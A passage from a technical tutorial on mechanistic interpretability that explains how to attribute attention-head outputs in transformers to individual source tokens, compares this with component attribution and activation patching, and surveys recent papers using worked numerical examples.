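The largest term, 1.6, depends on both "mood" and "dreadful", and no calculation can determine how much of it belongs to each. For the same reason, UNPACK has to use a rule to assign the shares.

For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, each state is a sum of 144 terms (the embedding and 143 head and MLP outputs), which makes 20,736 pairs for every source position. Sparse autoencoder features can make this list easier to read. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the match as a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases. Each feature term is the product of the two activations, which show whether the pair was present in this text, and a number that depends only on the model's weights. That number shows which pairs the head would match in any text.

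The features that attract attention to a position need not be the ones the head then moves from it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) lists this as a weakness of its own method, which looks for features that do both. There is some evidence that the two go together, since preliminary experiments in *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, favoured features learned jointly from what moves and where it moves over features learned without regard to attention. A strong sentiment feature at the comma may well have helped to attract head A's attention, but that has to be checked in the pair terms.

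### Why the weight itself doesn't split

The softmax exponentiates the matches, which turns sums into products, and then divides each result by the total over all positions. If every other match stays the same, removing the 1.6 term from the comma's match lowers the comma's weight from 0.10 to 0.022, and removing only the 0.4 term lowers it to 0.069. These two drops add up to 0.109, more than the whole weight, but removing both terms lowers the weight by only 0.085.

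A large term may also have no effect, since a pair that adds the same amount to the score at every position leaves the attention weights unchanged.

The ratio of two weights does split exactly, because the total cancels:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im} .$$

We can therefore explain why the start token got more weight than the comma, even though we can't divide up either weight. The gap between their matches is 1.95 with "mood" and 3.95 with "name", and the whole difference comes from the row for "mood" in the table above.

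For small changes, we can also estimate the effect on the concept score. If the matches change by $\delta_m$, and $S$ is the head's total score, then

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_m \alpha_m\,(v_m \cdot d - S)\,\delta_m .$$

For head A, the factors in front of $\delta_m$ are −0.245 for the start token, 0.03 for "dreadful" and 0.215 for the comma. The start token's factor is negative because attention to it reduces attention to tokens with sentiment. For "mood", which adds 2.0 at two positions, the formula predicts an effect of 0.49, but the true effect is 0.286. The estimate is useful for finding candidates, but calculating the effect of a change this large requires the full softmax.

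### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Anthropic's researchers had been holding attention patterns fixed when they drew attribution graphs, which show how features in a model lead to its output. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, because they left out why heads attended where they did, which was the main part of the computation.

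To fix this, they train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, write the states at both positions as features plus a bias and an error, and list the pair terms of the match by size. They also calculate how much each head carried from a source feature to a target feature in the next layer. This "head loading" is a source contribution for one feature, with the target feature's vector in place of $d$ and its activation as an extra factor. Without features at every layer, the number of possible chains of heads between two features would grow exponentially with the number of layers between them.

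Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later stops at another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward from the first "Sally" match names in general and, more specifically, names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from these heads' key calculation, so the heads could still move the name itself. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

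The first "Aunt" indirectly influenced which token later heads attended to. Earlier heads that match first names with the titles before them had copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally", and the later heads used that information to find the name. A list of source contributions at the last token would show "Sally" but might omit "Aunt".

This intervention had to cover roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. With the attention of all other heads frozen, fewer than half as many heads were enough. The researchers suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to the name and compensate.

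Another experiment compares the statements that a banana is yellow and that it is red, which the model has to judge with "Yes" or "No". Both answers draw on similar features at "banana", so those features don't explain why the answers differ. But different heads carry them. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they clash. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Splitting the attention score by token could therefore identify the right source here without showing how the model reached its answer.

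The method explains how well a query and key match, but not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on competition from other positions. The terms at those positions are available, but a person has to search them for the ones that reduced attention. Rotary position encodings, which Llama uses, make $M$ depend on the distance between the two tokens, and no feature accounts for that effect. Autoencoder errors can also obscure where features came from. In a multiple-choice question, the heads found the right option by "correct answer" features in its keys, but errors made it hard to trace those features back to their source.

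### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which they presented at ICML 2026, find out what a head matches without training an autoencoder. They choose a property and collect queries $q$ together with keys $k$ that share it and keys that don't, keeping other properties equal as far as possible. Then they subtract the average products:

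$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{shared}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{not shared}] .$$

A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives pairs of directions, one in query space and one in key space, ordered by strength. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$ estimates how many dimensions the head uses for the property. In small heads trained on two known properties, this estimate was correct when the head had enough dimensions to keep both separate. When it didn't, the properties shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate them.

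In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that attend to items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Each of the five categories took one dimension. They then studied heads the model uses to identify which box contains the jam after a list of nine objects and their boxes. These heads match both the object's place in the list, which usually takes two or three dimensions, and the object itself, which takes nine or ten. This may help explain why Jermyn and colleagues struggled to reproduce attention patterns with features that each had a single query direction and a single key direction.

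To test the directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of two keys. For the categories, this moved much, but not all, of the attention to the other item. For the boxes, swapping the parts for place and object together moved most of the attention, while random directions had almost no effect.

Projecting the query onto the directions also splits the raw match into a part for place, a part for the object and a remainder. The remainder shows how much the explanation leaves out. If the place and object directions overlap, the parts depend on which property comes first. A larger limitation is that the property must be chosen in advance. For head A, someone would have to guess that the match concerns moods before collecting the pairs.

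### Looking at a head over many texts

An explanation that is correct for one prompt can still be misleading about what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows a head's attention over a broad dataset alongside its feature pairs. They warn that a head's behavior across such a dataset rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known for helping to measure the width of a line, but it also joins the pieces of long words and of years such as 1776. Its feature pairs suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986. Another head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, yet none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever the text is about to mention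 again, although Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced that this is a single behaviour. A head that looks like a "mood head" in film reviews may likewise have a different or broader role.

A third head shows how misleading a token's text can be. In 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. But in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. So the "a" was a relay token for the key, as the feature pairs revealed.

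HeadVis examines one pair of positions at a time, so it cannot show logic that depends on competition between keys. By June 2026, the tool covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### Patching values and weights separately

A simpler test shows whether steering matters at all before anyone tries to explain it. It needs a second prompt with the same number of tokens. Marking its numbers with a prime, we compute head A's score twice more:

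$$\text{values patched: } \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v'_j \cdot d), \qquad \text{weights patched: } \sum_j \alpha'_j\,(v_j \cdot d).$$

The earlier "delightful" prompt changed only the values, and "name" changes only the weights. Changing both words gives a mixed case, if we assume that the weights are the same as with "name" alone:

| Words changed | Original score | Values patched | Weights patched | Both patched |
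|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" to "delightful" | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| "mood" to "name" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Both | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.064 | −0.026 |

In the last row, patching the values lowers the score by 0.49 and patching the weights lowers it by 0.286, but patching both lowers it by only 0.376. Moving attention away from the comma lowers the score when the comma holds negative sentiment and raises it when the comma holds positive sentiment. All four numbers are therefore worth reporting, instead of a percentage for each side.

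For one head's direct score, we can calculate this from stored numbers. To include the effect on later layers, we put the patched output into the original run and compute the rest of the forward pass.

If the weights matter, the next step is to patch the query and the key separately. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* recomputes one head's query-key matches using the original query and the other run's keys, and leaves the values unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the circuit for the indirect-object task, sends the change in one head's output into only the query, key or value input of a later head and freezes the other heads. In the film example, this second method could confirm that head C affects head A through the query.

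Patching a source's state can change both its key and its value, so it doesn't separate their effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that patching only along a chosen direction can make this worse. Let $a$ be the direction in the source state that raises the match with the current query, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' states. Patching the whole state changes the match by $a \cdot \Delta$, while patching along a unit vector $u$ changes it by $(a \cdot u)(u \cdot \Delta)$. With $a = (2, 0)$ and $\Delta = (0, 2)$, patching the whole state doesn't change the match, but patching along the diagonal between them raises it by 2. A direction trained to change the model's output might therefore work by drawing attention to the source that the real difference between the prompts would not. Freezing the attention weights during the patch rules this out.

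### Assembling words: mostly values

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama-2-7B puts a word together when it arrives in pieces, and found an effect that ran almost entirely through the values. They artificially split words that the model knows as one token and compared the late state at the last piece with the state for the whole word. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but it does badly with "error" from "err" and "or".

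They then copied internal values at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word, as a share of the gap between the two runs. Nothing they copied before Layer 1, the model's second layer, had any effect. In Layer 1, the attention results over 6,409 such pairs were:

| Copied into the failed run | Share of the gap closed |
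|---|---|
| Head 27 | 17% |
| Heads 24 and 28 together | a further 7% |
| Heads 24, 27 and 28 together | 39% |
| The whole attention output | 53% |

The three heads' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, so ranking heads one at a time would understate their effect. When Busigin and Pinter tested the parts of attention separately, the values at the first piece accounted for almost the whole effect. Copying queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little.

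The design makes a small role for queries likely, because both words in a pair end in the same piece and so start with the same state at that position. But another measurement also suggests that queries matter little. When paired words shared the first piece and differed in the second, the queries could differ, yet the average cosine similarity between outputs was 0.998 for head 27, 0.923 for head 24 and 0.834 for head 28. When the first pieces differed, all three fell to between 0.14 and 0.23. These heads apparently attend to the previous piece in much the same way whatever the current piece is, and their output depends on the previous piece.

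For such heads, freezing attention leaves out little. The source contributions still wouldn't show the finished word, because the heads write only a weak signal that the MLP combines with the last piece. These inputs also contained only a start token and two pieces, so the heads had few positions to attend to. The separate test of values and patterns covered only Llama-2-7B, although the division of roles between attention and MLPs appeared in all twelve models studied.

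The result is different when a model chooses among several examples in a prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model inferring a task from examples, some of which fit more than one task. It compared normal runs with runs in which the examples couldn't attend to each other, and combined the queries and keys from one with the values from the other. It then measured how well the resulting heads' output made the model perform the task on a prompt without examples. Letting the examples attend to each other helped most consistently through the queries and keys, especially when some examples were ambiguous, while the effect through the values varied more. In that setting, an account based on frozen attention would show what each example supplied but miss much of how the model came to favour the informative ones.

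## Comparing token attribution with attribution to components

The table of source contributions has a row for every head and a column for every source token. Component attribution keeps only the row totals, while a ranking of tokens keeps only the column totals. The two can seem to disagree even when both are correct, because each sums numbers that may have opposite signs.

### Heads by tokens

Head B moves sentiment from "dreadful" to the comma, and head C copies to the final colon the information that a mood comes next. Suppose another head, D, also writes at the final colon. It gives half its attention weight to the start token and a quarter each to "dreadful" and the comma. The transformed values from these tokens have dot products of 0, 1.6 and −1.4 with $d$, in that order.

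| Head | Start token | "dreadful" | Comma | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Head D | 0 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Total for the token | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

Head D moved more along $d$ than head A did, adding 0.40 and taking away 0.35, but these nearly cancel in its row total. The row totals therefore make head D look idle and attribute almost all of the overall 0.40 to head A. The comma is head A's main source of negative sentiment, but the column totals make it look like a token that lowers the score.

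Head D's small total also depends on this text. If we mask the comma in head D, the weight on "dreadful" rises to 0.33 and the head's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.53, which is more than head A's. Someone who had dropped head D from the analysis because of its small total couldn't explain this change.

A simple safeguard is to print the sum of absolute values next to each total. Head A would then have 0.35 and 0.35, head D 0.05 and 0.75, and the comma −0.10 and 0.60. A large gap between the two numbers means the row or column needs to be read entry by entry.

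### Cancellation in real models

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, looked for similar cancellation while searching GPT-2 small for the circuit, or small part of the model, that carries out the indirect-object task. They scored every connection between two components at every token position by estimating how much patching it would change the output. They then ranked the connections twice, once by the sum of their absolute scores over positions and once by the sum of their signed scores, which lets opposite signs cancel.

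Of the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. Only 3.9% differed between subsets of the data ranked by the same method. Summing over positions also favours connections with small effects at many positions over those with one large effect, and this changed the top 1% by about as much. The positions in this test include those where components operate, not only the tokens that heads read, so the figures show that cancellation matters but not how many heads resemble head D.

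*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in five models, signed sums over positions kept 87 to 93% of the total size of the scores, so 7 to 13% cancelled. The two results are compatible, because a small amount of cancellation can still change the order at the top of a list if it is concentrated in a few important connections.

A head can also do different things at different positions. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by patching. In one small model, other researchers had found by hand that a head served two functions at different positions. ACDC recovered a very similar circuit but couldn't separate the two functions, because it treated the head as one unit across all positions. This was done to save time and isn't a fundamental limit of patching.

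Haklay and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each head separate connections for every position it reads. They replace the value, key or query vector at one position with the one from a contrasting prompt, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient of the model's result. If the result is the concept score immediately after the head writes, the gradient is $d$, and the estimate for the value at source $j$ becomes

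$$\alpha_j\,(v'_j - v_j)\cdot d .$$

The estimate for the value measures how the source token's contribution changes when the attention weights are frozen. The estimate for the key lets those weights change, so it measures how the source token affects where the head attends. On the greater-than task, where a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, circuits that took position into account were about as faithful to the model as circuits that ignored it, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

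Haklay and colleagues combine texts of different lengths by grouping tokens into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence, and adding up the signed scores within each span. This makes larger datasets manageable, but scores with opposite signs can again cancel within a span.

### When the row totals are enough

Component attribution works well for finding a head that can be used to control a model. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that state a wrong capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. They measured how far each head's output in Pythia-1.4b favoured the memorised answer, Warsaw, over the one in the prompt, and found one head that consistently favoured the memorised answer. Multiplying that head's value vectors by a negative number raised the share of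 answers that followed the prompt to 88% and lowered the share of memorised answers to 4%.

Yu and colleagues didn't need to split the head's output by source token for this purpose, and they didn't, so their result doesn't show whether the head drew on "Poland" in the statement, "Poland" in the question, or another token. The 88% also doesn't measure how much the head normally contributes, because multiplying the head's output by a negative factor reverses it instead of removing it.

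### Logit attribution by source token

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) shows what splitting by source token can add to attribution by component. The paper studies how Pythia-2.8b completes 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Direct logit attribution, the usual method, measures how much each component directly raises the logit of the right answer. The paper extends this method to source tokens by computing source contributions with the answer's output vector in place of $d$, as Gema and colleagues later did.

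They summed these contributions over the subject tokens ("The Colosseum") and over the relation tokens ("is in the country of"), then averaged each sum over prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if its average from the subject was more than ten times its average from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. Among the ten heads that contributed most to each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed.

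Subject heads promote facts about the subject regardless of the question. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, some still promote "basketball". Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one. The right answer ranks highest because the contributions add up.

Mixed heads do both, which their totals alone would hide. The following numbers are for one mixed head and prompts ending in "plays the sport of":

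| Subject | Answer | From the subject | From the relation | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| Mike Trout | baseball | 0.522 | 0.603 | 1.127 |
| Tom Brady | football | 0.893 | 0.561 | 1.456 |

For Jordan, the relation tokens supply over 70% of what the head adds to "basketball", but they add slightly more to "games" (1.082). The head still adds more to "basketball" in total because the subject tokens add more to it than to "games".

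Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the factor-of-ten boundary is somewhat arbitrary. It also works poorly when contributions have opposite signs. If "dreadful" and the comma are the two groups, the rule would classify both heads A and D as mixed, even though the tokens reinforce each other in head A and nearly cancel in head D.

A more serious problem is that the relation tokens come after the subject, so they may already hold information about it. Chughtai and colleagues found this in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When they blocked the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted much the same set of sports whoever the player was, so it had been getting information about the player through the relation tokens.

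They warn that splitting by source token mostly makes sense for short prompts like theirs and may mislead in longer contexts, where models can store information on intermediate tokens. The Pythia-6.9b example suggests the problem can arise even within a single sentence.

### Information flow routes and patched circuits

Ferrando and Voita trace information flow routes by following large vectors back through the model, without patching. To see whether the routes lead to the same heads as patching, they compared them with published circuits in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. They counted a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its connections passed the importance threshold, and recorded how often each head was active.

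On the indirect-object task, the routes consisted largely of heads that patching had already identified. Several other heads were active on nearly every prompt but absent from the circuit found by patching. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted each head's activity on prompts with three different names. They contribute to the prediction, but they do the same thing whether or not a name repeats.

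The subtraction also showed that a head in the patched circuit can be necessary for the task without being specialised for it. Heads that attend to the previous token were active on both kinds of prompt.

The researchers who first mapped the greater-than circuit used contrasting prompts in which the starting year ends in 01. With those prompts, Ferrando and Voita found almost no change in which heads were active. They point out that a model still has to compare years to continue after 01, since 00 would be wrong. When the starting year ended in 00 instead, the known greater-than heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the choice of contrasting prompt.

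The evidence for fragility is weaker than it looks, because a head can be equally active on two prompts and still write different outputs. In the earlier example with "dreadful" and "delightful", head A had the same attention weights on both prompts but moved sentiment of opposite signs from the comma. Counting how often it was active would show no difference, while patching its output would change the concept score by 0.49. The greater-than heads may likewise be active after both 41 and 01 but promote different years, so the 01 result doesn't show that the original circuit was wrong.

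Speed is a clearer advantage. For 50 examples of the indirect-object task, Ferrando and Voita's method found the routes in 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes on a single GPU that they cite for ACDC. That is about 100 times faster, although they took the ACDC figure from its own paper and did not run both methods side by side. The advantage must be much smaller against newer approximations of patching. Ferrando and colleagues describe one that scores every connection using two forward passes and one backward pass.

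### The case for patching

Patching tests what happens when a value changes, which routes and source contributions do not. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) therefore treats patching as the causal reference for finding which parts of the model matter. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses gradients, and nonlinear parts of the model can make it wrong.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases all its evaluations on patching. In its main setup, a component only takes values that it would have on another input. This avoids some of the unusual states that noise or zeros can produce, although a mixture of values from two runs may still be unusual.

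They also view the contrasting prompt differently, saying that it largely defines the task. For example, replacing a name in the indirect-object task with a random one tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name. On this view, a result that changes with the contrasting prompt isn't necessarily unreliable, because different contrasting prompts may test different things. The benchmark fixes the contrasting prompt for every example so that methods can be compared fairly.

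The same applies to the direction being traced. Chughtai and colleagues note that earlier work on the indirect-object task measured how far one name's logit exceeded the other's. That measure leaves out how the model knows to produce a name at all. Similarly, a sentiment direction computed by subtracting activations on positive texts from those on negative texts would leave out a head that only moved the information that a mood comes next.

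Patching can test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by replacing everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues measure its faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's result with the circuit $C$ intact, with the whole network $N$ intact, or with every component replaced. A faithful circuit has $f = 1$.

For example, a circuit built from the three positive entries in the table for heads A and D gives a score of 0.75, compared with 0.40 for both heads in full, so its faithfulness is 1.88. The circuit produces negative sentiment well but describes the two heads poorly, because it leaves out the −0.35 entry. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures over a range of circuit sizes. One rewards a high $f$, and the other penalises any distance between $f$ and 1. The second is usually better for tracing a concept, because a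 token that lowers the score is part of the explanation.

A reasonable compromise is to rank connections with a fast method and then confirm the important ones with patching, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes as common practice. But the fast method has to keep positive contributions separate from negative ones, and each position separate from the others, or a head like D may never be tested with patching.

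### Direct and total effects

A source contribution is a direct effect, meaning what a head adds directly to the score. Ordinary patching measures a total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the patched value.

Heads B and C add nothing along $d$ at the colon, so their rows in the table would be all zeros. But head A's contribution falls by 0.20 without the sentiment that head B put at the comma, and by 0.286 without the information from head C, so patching would find both heads.

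Parts of a total effect can also cancel. Suppose that 0.28 of the 0.35 that head D subtracts from the score comes from what head B wrote at the comma. Removing head B's output would lower head A's contribution by 0.20 and raise head D's by 0.28, so the score would rise by 0.08. Someone looking only at this total could conclude that head B suppresses negative sentiment, even though head B moved that sentiment to the comma.

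Patching only selected connections can separate these effects. Chughtai and colleagues removed only each group's direct connection to the output, because earlier work had shown that other components compensate for ordinary removals. Removing this connection from any one of their four groups (subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs) made the model's predictions worse. For sports, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 17% without subject heads and by 346% without mixed heads. For countries, the increases were 250% and 375% respectively, so a group's importance for one question is a poor guide to its importance for another.

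### When MLPs at the target make the concept

Some disagreements remain after we account for signs and direct effects. If an MLP at the target builds the concept, as could happen with the Tylenol doses, the table's entries along $d$ are small even though removing a source token would change the score considerably.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied this with questions that have several answers, such as "List three cities from China". They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on cities, songs and films, and kept only the cases where all three answers were correct.

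They first measured what attention moved from a chosen word to the last token. Their method, Token Lens, adds up what all the heads in a layer move from that word and converts the sum into logits. For a given answer, this is the column total for the word in that layer. In the middle layers, attention to the subject mostly raised the logit of the subject itself, "China" in this example. It raised the logits of the answers much less, and the effect was clearer for cities than for songs or films.

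To find out what the MLPs did with this information, they set the attention weights from the last token to the subject to zero in every head and layer. They recorded each MLP's output at the last token before and after, and converted the difference into logits. If $m^{\ell}$ is the ordinary output in layer $\ell$ and $\tilde m^{\ell}$ is the output after blocking, the corresponding measure for a concept score is

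$$(m^{\ell} - \tilde m^{\ell})\cdot d .$$

From the middle layers onwards, the differences were positive for all three answers, so the MLPs promoted the answers more when the last token could attend to the subject. Yan and Jia conclude that attention delivers the subject and the MLPs use it to recall the answers. A table of source contributions for "Beijing" would therefore understate the contribution of "China".

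In late layers, attention to an answer the model had already given lowered that answer's logit, and the MLPs lowered it further. But blocking attention to earlier answers also made the MLPs promote new answers less. The same token can therefore lower one word's logit and raise another's, and some of its influence appears only in the MLP terms.

These results seem to conflict with those from Pythia-2.8b, where Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs at the last token promoted many possible answers without favouring the right one. Differences between the models and questions may fully explain this. Yan and Jia also tracked only the subject and the three answers. Without a comparison to, say, cities in other countries, it is hard to tell how much of the promotion was specific to Chinese cities rather than cities in general.

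Yan and Jia mention other limits. They used one prompt template for each model and dataset, and converting internal vectors into logits is less reliable in early layers. They also can't fully distinguish an MLP that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already present. When they blocked the last token's attention to itself, the MLPs promoted the answers more strongly than before, which looks like compensation. A change in an MLP's output can therefore be a response to the block rather than what the MLP normally does.

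In the film example, the MLPs at the colon add 0.12 to the concept score. If blocking the colon from attending to "dreadful" and the comma lowers this to 0.03, then 0.09 of the MLP contribution depends on those two tokens. This figure is better listed separately than added to the column totals, because it is the effect of an intervention, and the effects of blocking each token alone may not add up to it. For example, they might be 0.08 and 0.06, which add up to 0.14.

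### Choosing the next measurement

The pattern of disagreement usually suggests a cause that one more measurement can check:

| What the results show | Likely cause | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| A head's total is near zero, but blocking one of its sources changes the score a lot | Its sources have opposite signs | The head's contribution from each source token |
| A token's total is near zero, but single heads take a lot from it | Some heads use it to raise the score and others to lower it | The token's contribution through each head |
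| A head adds nothing at the target, but patching it changes the score | It fills a relay token or steers a later head | The effect of patching it into only the value, key or query of later heads |
| A head contributes a lot, but patching it changes little | Later parts compensate, or the head does the same on the contrasting prompt | The effect with later parts frozen, and the head's contribution on both prompts |
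| A head appears in the routes but not in the patched circuit | It is generic, or it writes something unrelated to the concept | Its contribution along $d$ on both prompts |
| The largest contribution comes from a token that doesn't express the concept | The token is a relay | The sources of that token's state, and the effect of blocking its attention to them |
| Token totals are small and MLP terms are large | An MLP at the target makes the concept from other information | The change in the MLP terms after blocking attention to the suspected tokens |
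| Patching gives different circuits with different contrasting prompts | The prompts test different things | The same patch on prompts that differ only in the concept |

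## Long prompts and models with other kinds of attention

The calculations so far assume that we can read a model's attention weights and that each weight belongs to one token. Neither assumption holds for many current models. Optimised attention code such as FlashAttention doesn't store the table of weights. Some newer designs merge tokens or skip most of them, and others replace most attention layers with layers that keep a recurrent state.

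### One row per head

Tracing needs only the attention weights from the target position, one row per head. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads has 4,096 such rows. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, they hold about 410 million weights, or 0.8 GB at 16 bits each. The weights from all positions would number about 20 trillion and take up 41 TB.

We can recompute the row from the keys and values that the model stores anyway:

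1. Run the model with its ordinary optimised code, and record each head's query at the target.
2. Compute that query's raw match with every stored key, and apply the softmax.
3. Combine these weights with the stored raw values and $W_O^\top d$, as before, to get the source contributions.
4. Average the raw values using the recomputed weights, and compare the result with what the head actually computed.

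The last step catches the common mistake of recording the query too early. Many models rotate queries and keys according to position, and some, such as Qwen3, also normalise them. Computing the full transformed values instead would require 3.4 trillion numbers for a residual stream of width 8,192.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recomputes attention in this way to estimate which parts of a prompt template (such as a user's question or a retrieved document) the model used to produce an output. It uses 32-bit precision so that very small weights don't round to zero. The median time per call was 0.12 to 0.20 seconds on four small models. Recording the same values while Qwen3-8B was generating text added about 2% to the generation time.

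A knockout that blocks only the target's attention also takes little compute, about as much as generating one token. Earlier positions can't attend to the target, so their stored keys and values don't change. But blocking relay tokens from attending to a source means recomputing everything after that source, which can be nearly the whole prompt.

### Grouping tokens into spans

A list of 100,000 contributions is too long to read, so it helps to add them up over paragraphs, documents or messages. We can store separate sums of the positive and negative contributions for each head and span, so that cancellation stays visible. If "dreadful" and the comma belong to the same span, head D has sums of 0.40 and −0.35 instead of a single sum of 0.05. With 200 spans, the table has only 1.6 million numbers. It also helps to store the largest single contribution, because one token that adds 0.25 gives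 the same sum as 1,000 tokens that add 0.00025 each.

Heads can also cancel each other. Xu and colleagues construct a case in which one head gives a weight of 0.6 to one span and 0.4 to another. A second head attends only to the first span and writes the negative of what the first head writes from it. Nothing from the first span reaches the output, although both heads attend to it more than to the second.

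Their experiments also support keeping heads separate. They trained a classifier on each head's attention to each part of the prompt, and averaging the heads within each layer lowered its F1 score by 6.6 to 13.7 points. Weighting attention by the length of the transformed value vectors didn't help on Qwen3-8B. They trained the classifier on other language models' judgements of whether an output used a given part of the prompt, so these results concern the use of text in general, not a concept direction.

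Long prompts often repeat content, which can make a knockout misleading. If two copies can each supply the concept, blocking one may change almost nothing. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to a prompt. They measured how well each method distinguished the original from an unrelated distractor, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Removing the original alone scored 54 to 69, down from 93 to 97 without the copies, while their attention-based classifier scored at least 99. Source contributions list each copy separately, so they can show which spans to block together.

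### Shared keys and values

Heads that share keys and values, as in Llama 3, still have their own attention weights and output matrices, so the formula for the source contribution doesn't change. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives the layout of Gemma 4 31B, which has 32 heads per layer. Two heads share each set of keys and values in 50 of its 60 layers, and eight do in the other 10.

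In those 10 layers, a token's key and value also come from the same vector. Editing that vector therefore changes both where heads attend and what they move. To patch only the values, we have to change the copy that the attention weights multiply without changing the copy used for matching.

Layers can also share keys and values. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026) lists several such designs, including Hymba from 2025. If a head in layer 20 reuses values from layer 10, its contribution depends on the source token's state at layer 10, so the next step of the trace has to start there.

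### Compressed keys and values

DeepSeek-V3 compresses each token's key and value into a shorter vector but keeps the tokens separate, so the source contribution is still exact. Its successor also merges tokens in some layers, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). These layers build each stored entry from two neighbouring blocks of tokens, so most tokens contribute to two entries. Each entry serves as both key and value for all heads.

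An entry is a weighted sum of vectors from its tokens, with a separate weight for each dimension. If we freeze these compression weights along with the attention weights, we can still split a head's score by token:

$$e_b = \sum_j S_{bj} \odot z_{bj}, \qquad c_{ij} = \sum_b \alpha_{ib}\,(S_{bj} \odot z_{bj})\cdot u_b .$$

Here $e_b$ is the entry, $z_{bj}$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies to it, and $S_{bj}$ holds the compression weights. The vector $u_b$ is $W_O^\top d$ adjusted for the entry's normalisation and for position, since DeepSeek-V4 rotates part of each entry and later rotates the head's output back.

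Suppose an entry merges "dreadful" and the comma with compression weights of 2/3 and 1/3 in every dimension, and head A gives the entry a weight of 0.30. Ignoring normalisation, "dreadful" contributes 0.30 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the comma contributes 0.30 × 1/3 × 2.5 = 0.25, the same as before.

The knockout does change, because masking the entry removes both tokens and the whole 0.35. To remove only the comma, we have to set its compression weight to zero before the weights are normalised to sum to 1. "Dreadful" then fills the entry, and head A adds 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 if its attention stays the same, compared with 0.111 when we could mask the comma directly. But this also changes the entry's key, so the attention weight will probably change. Since all heads and later positions use the same entry, testing only head A at the colon requires a separate altered copy.

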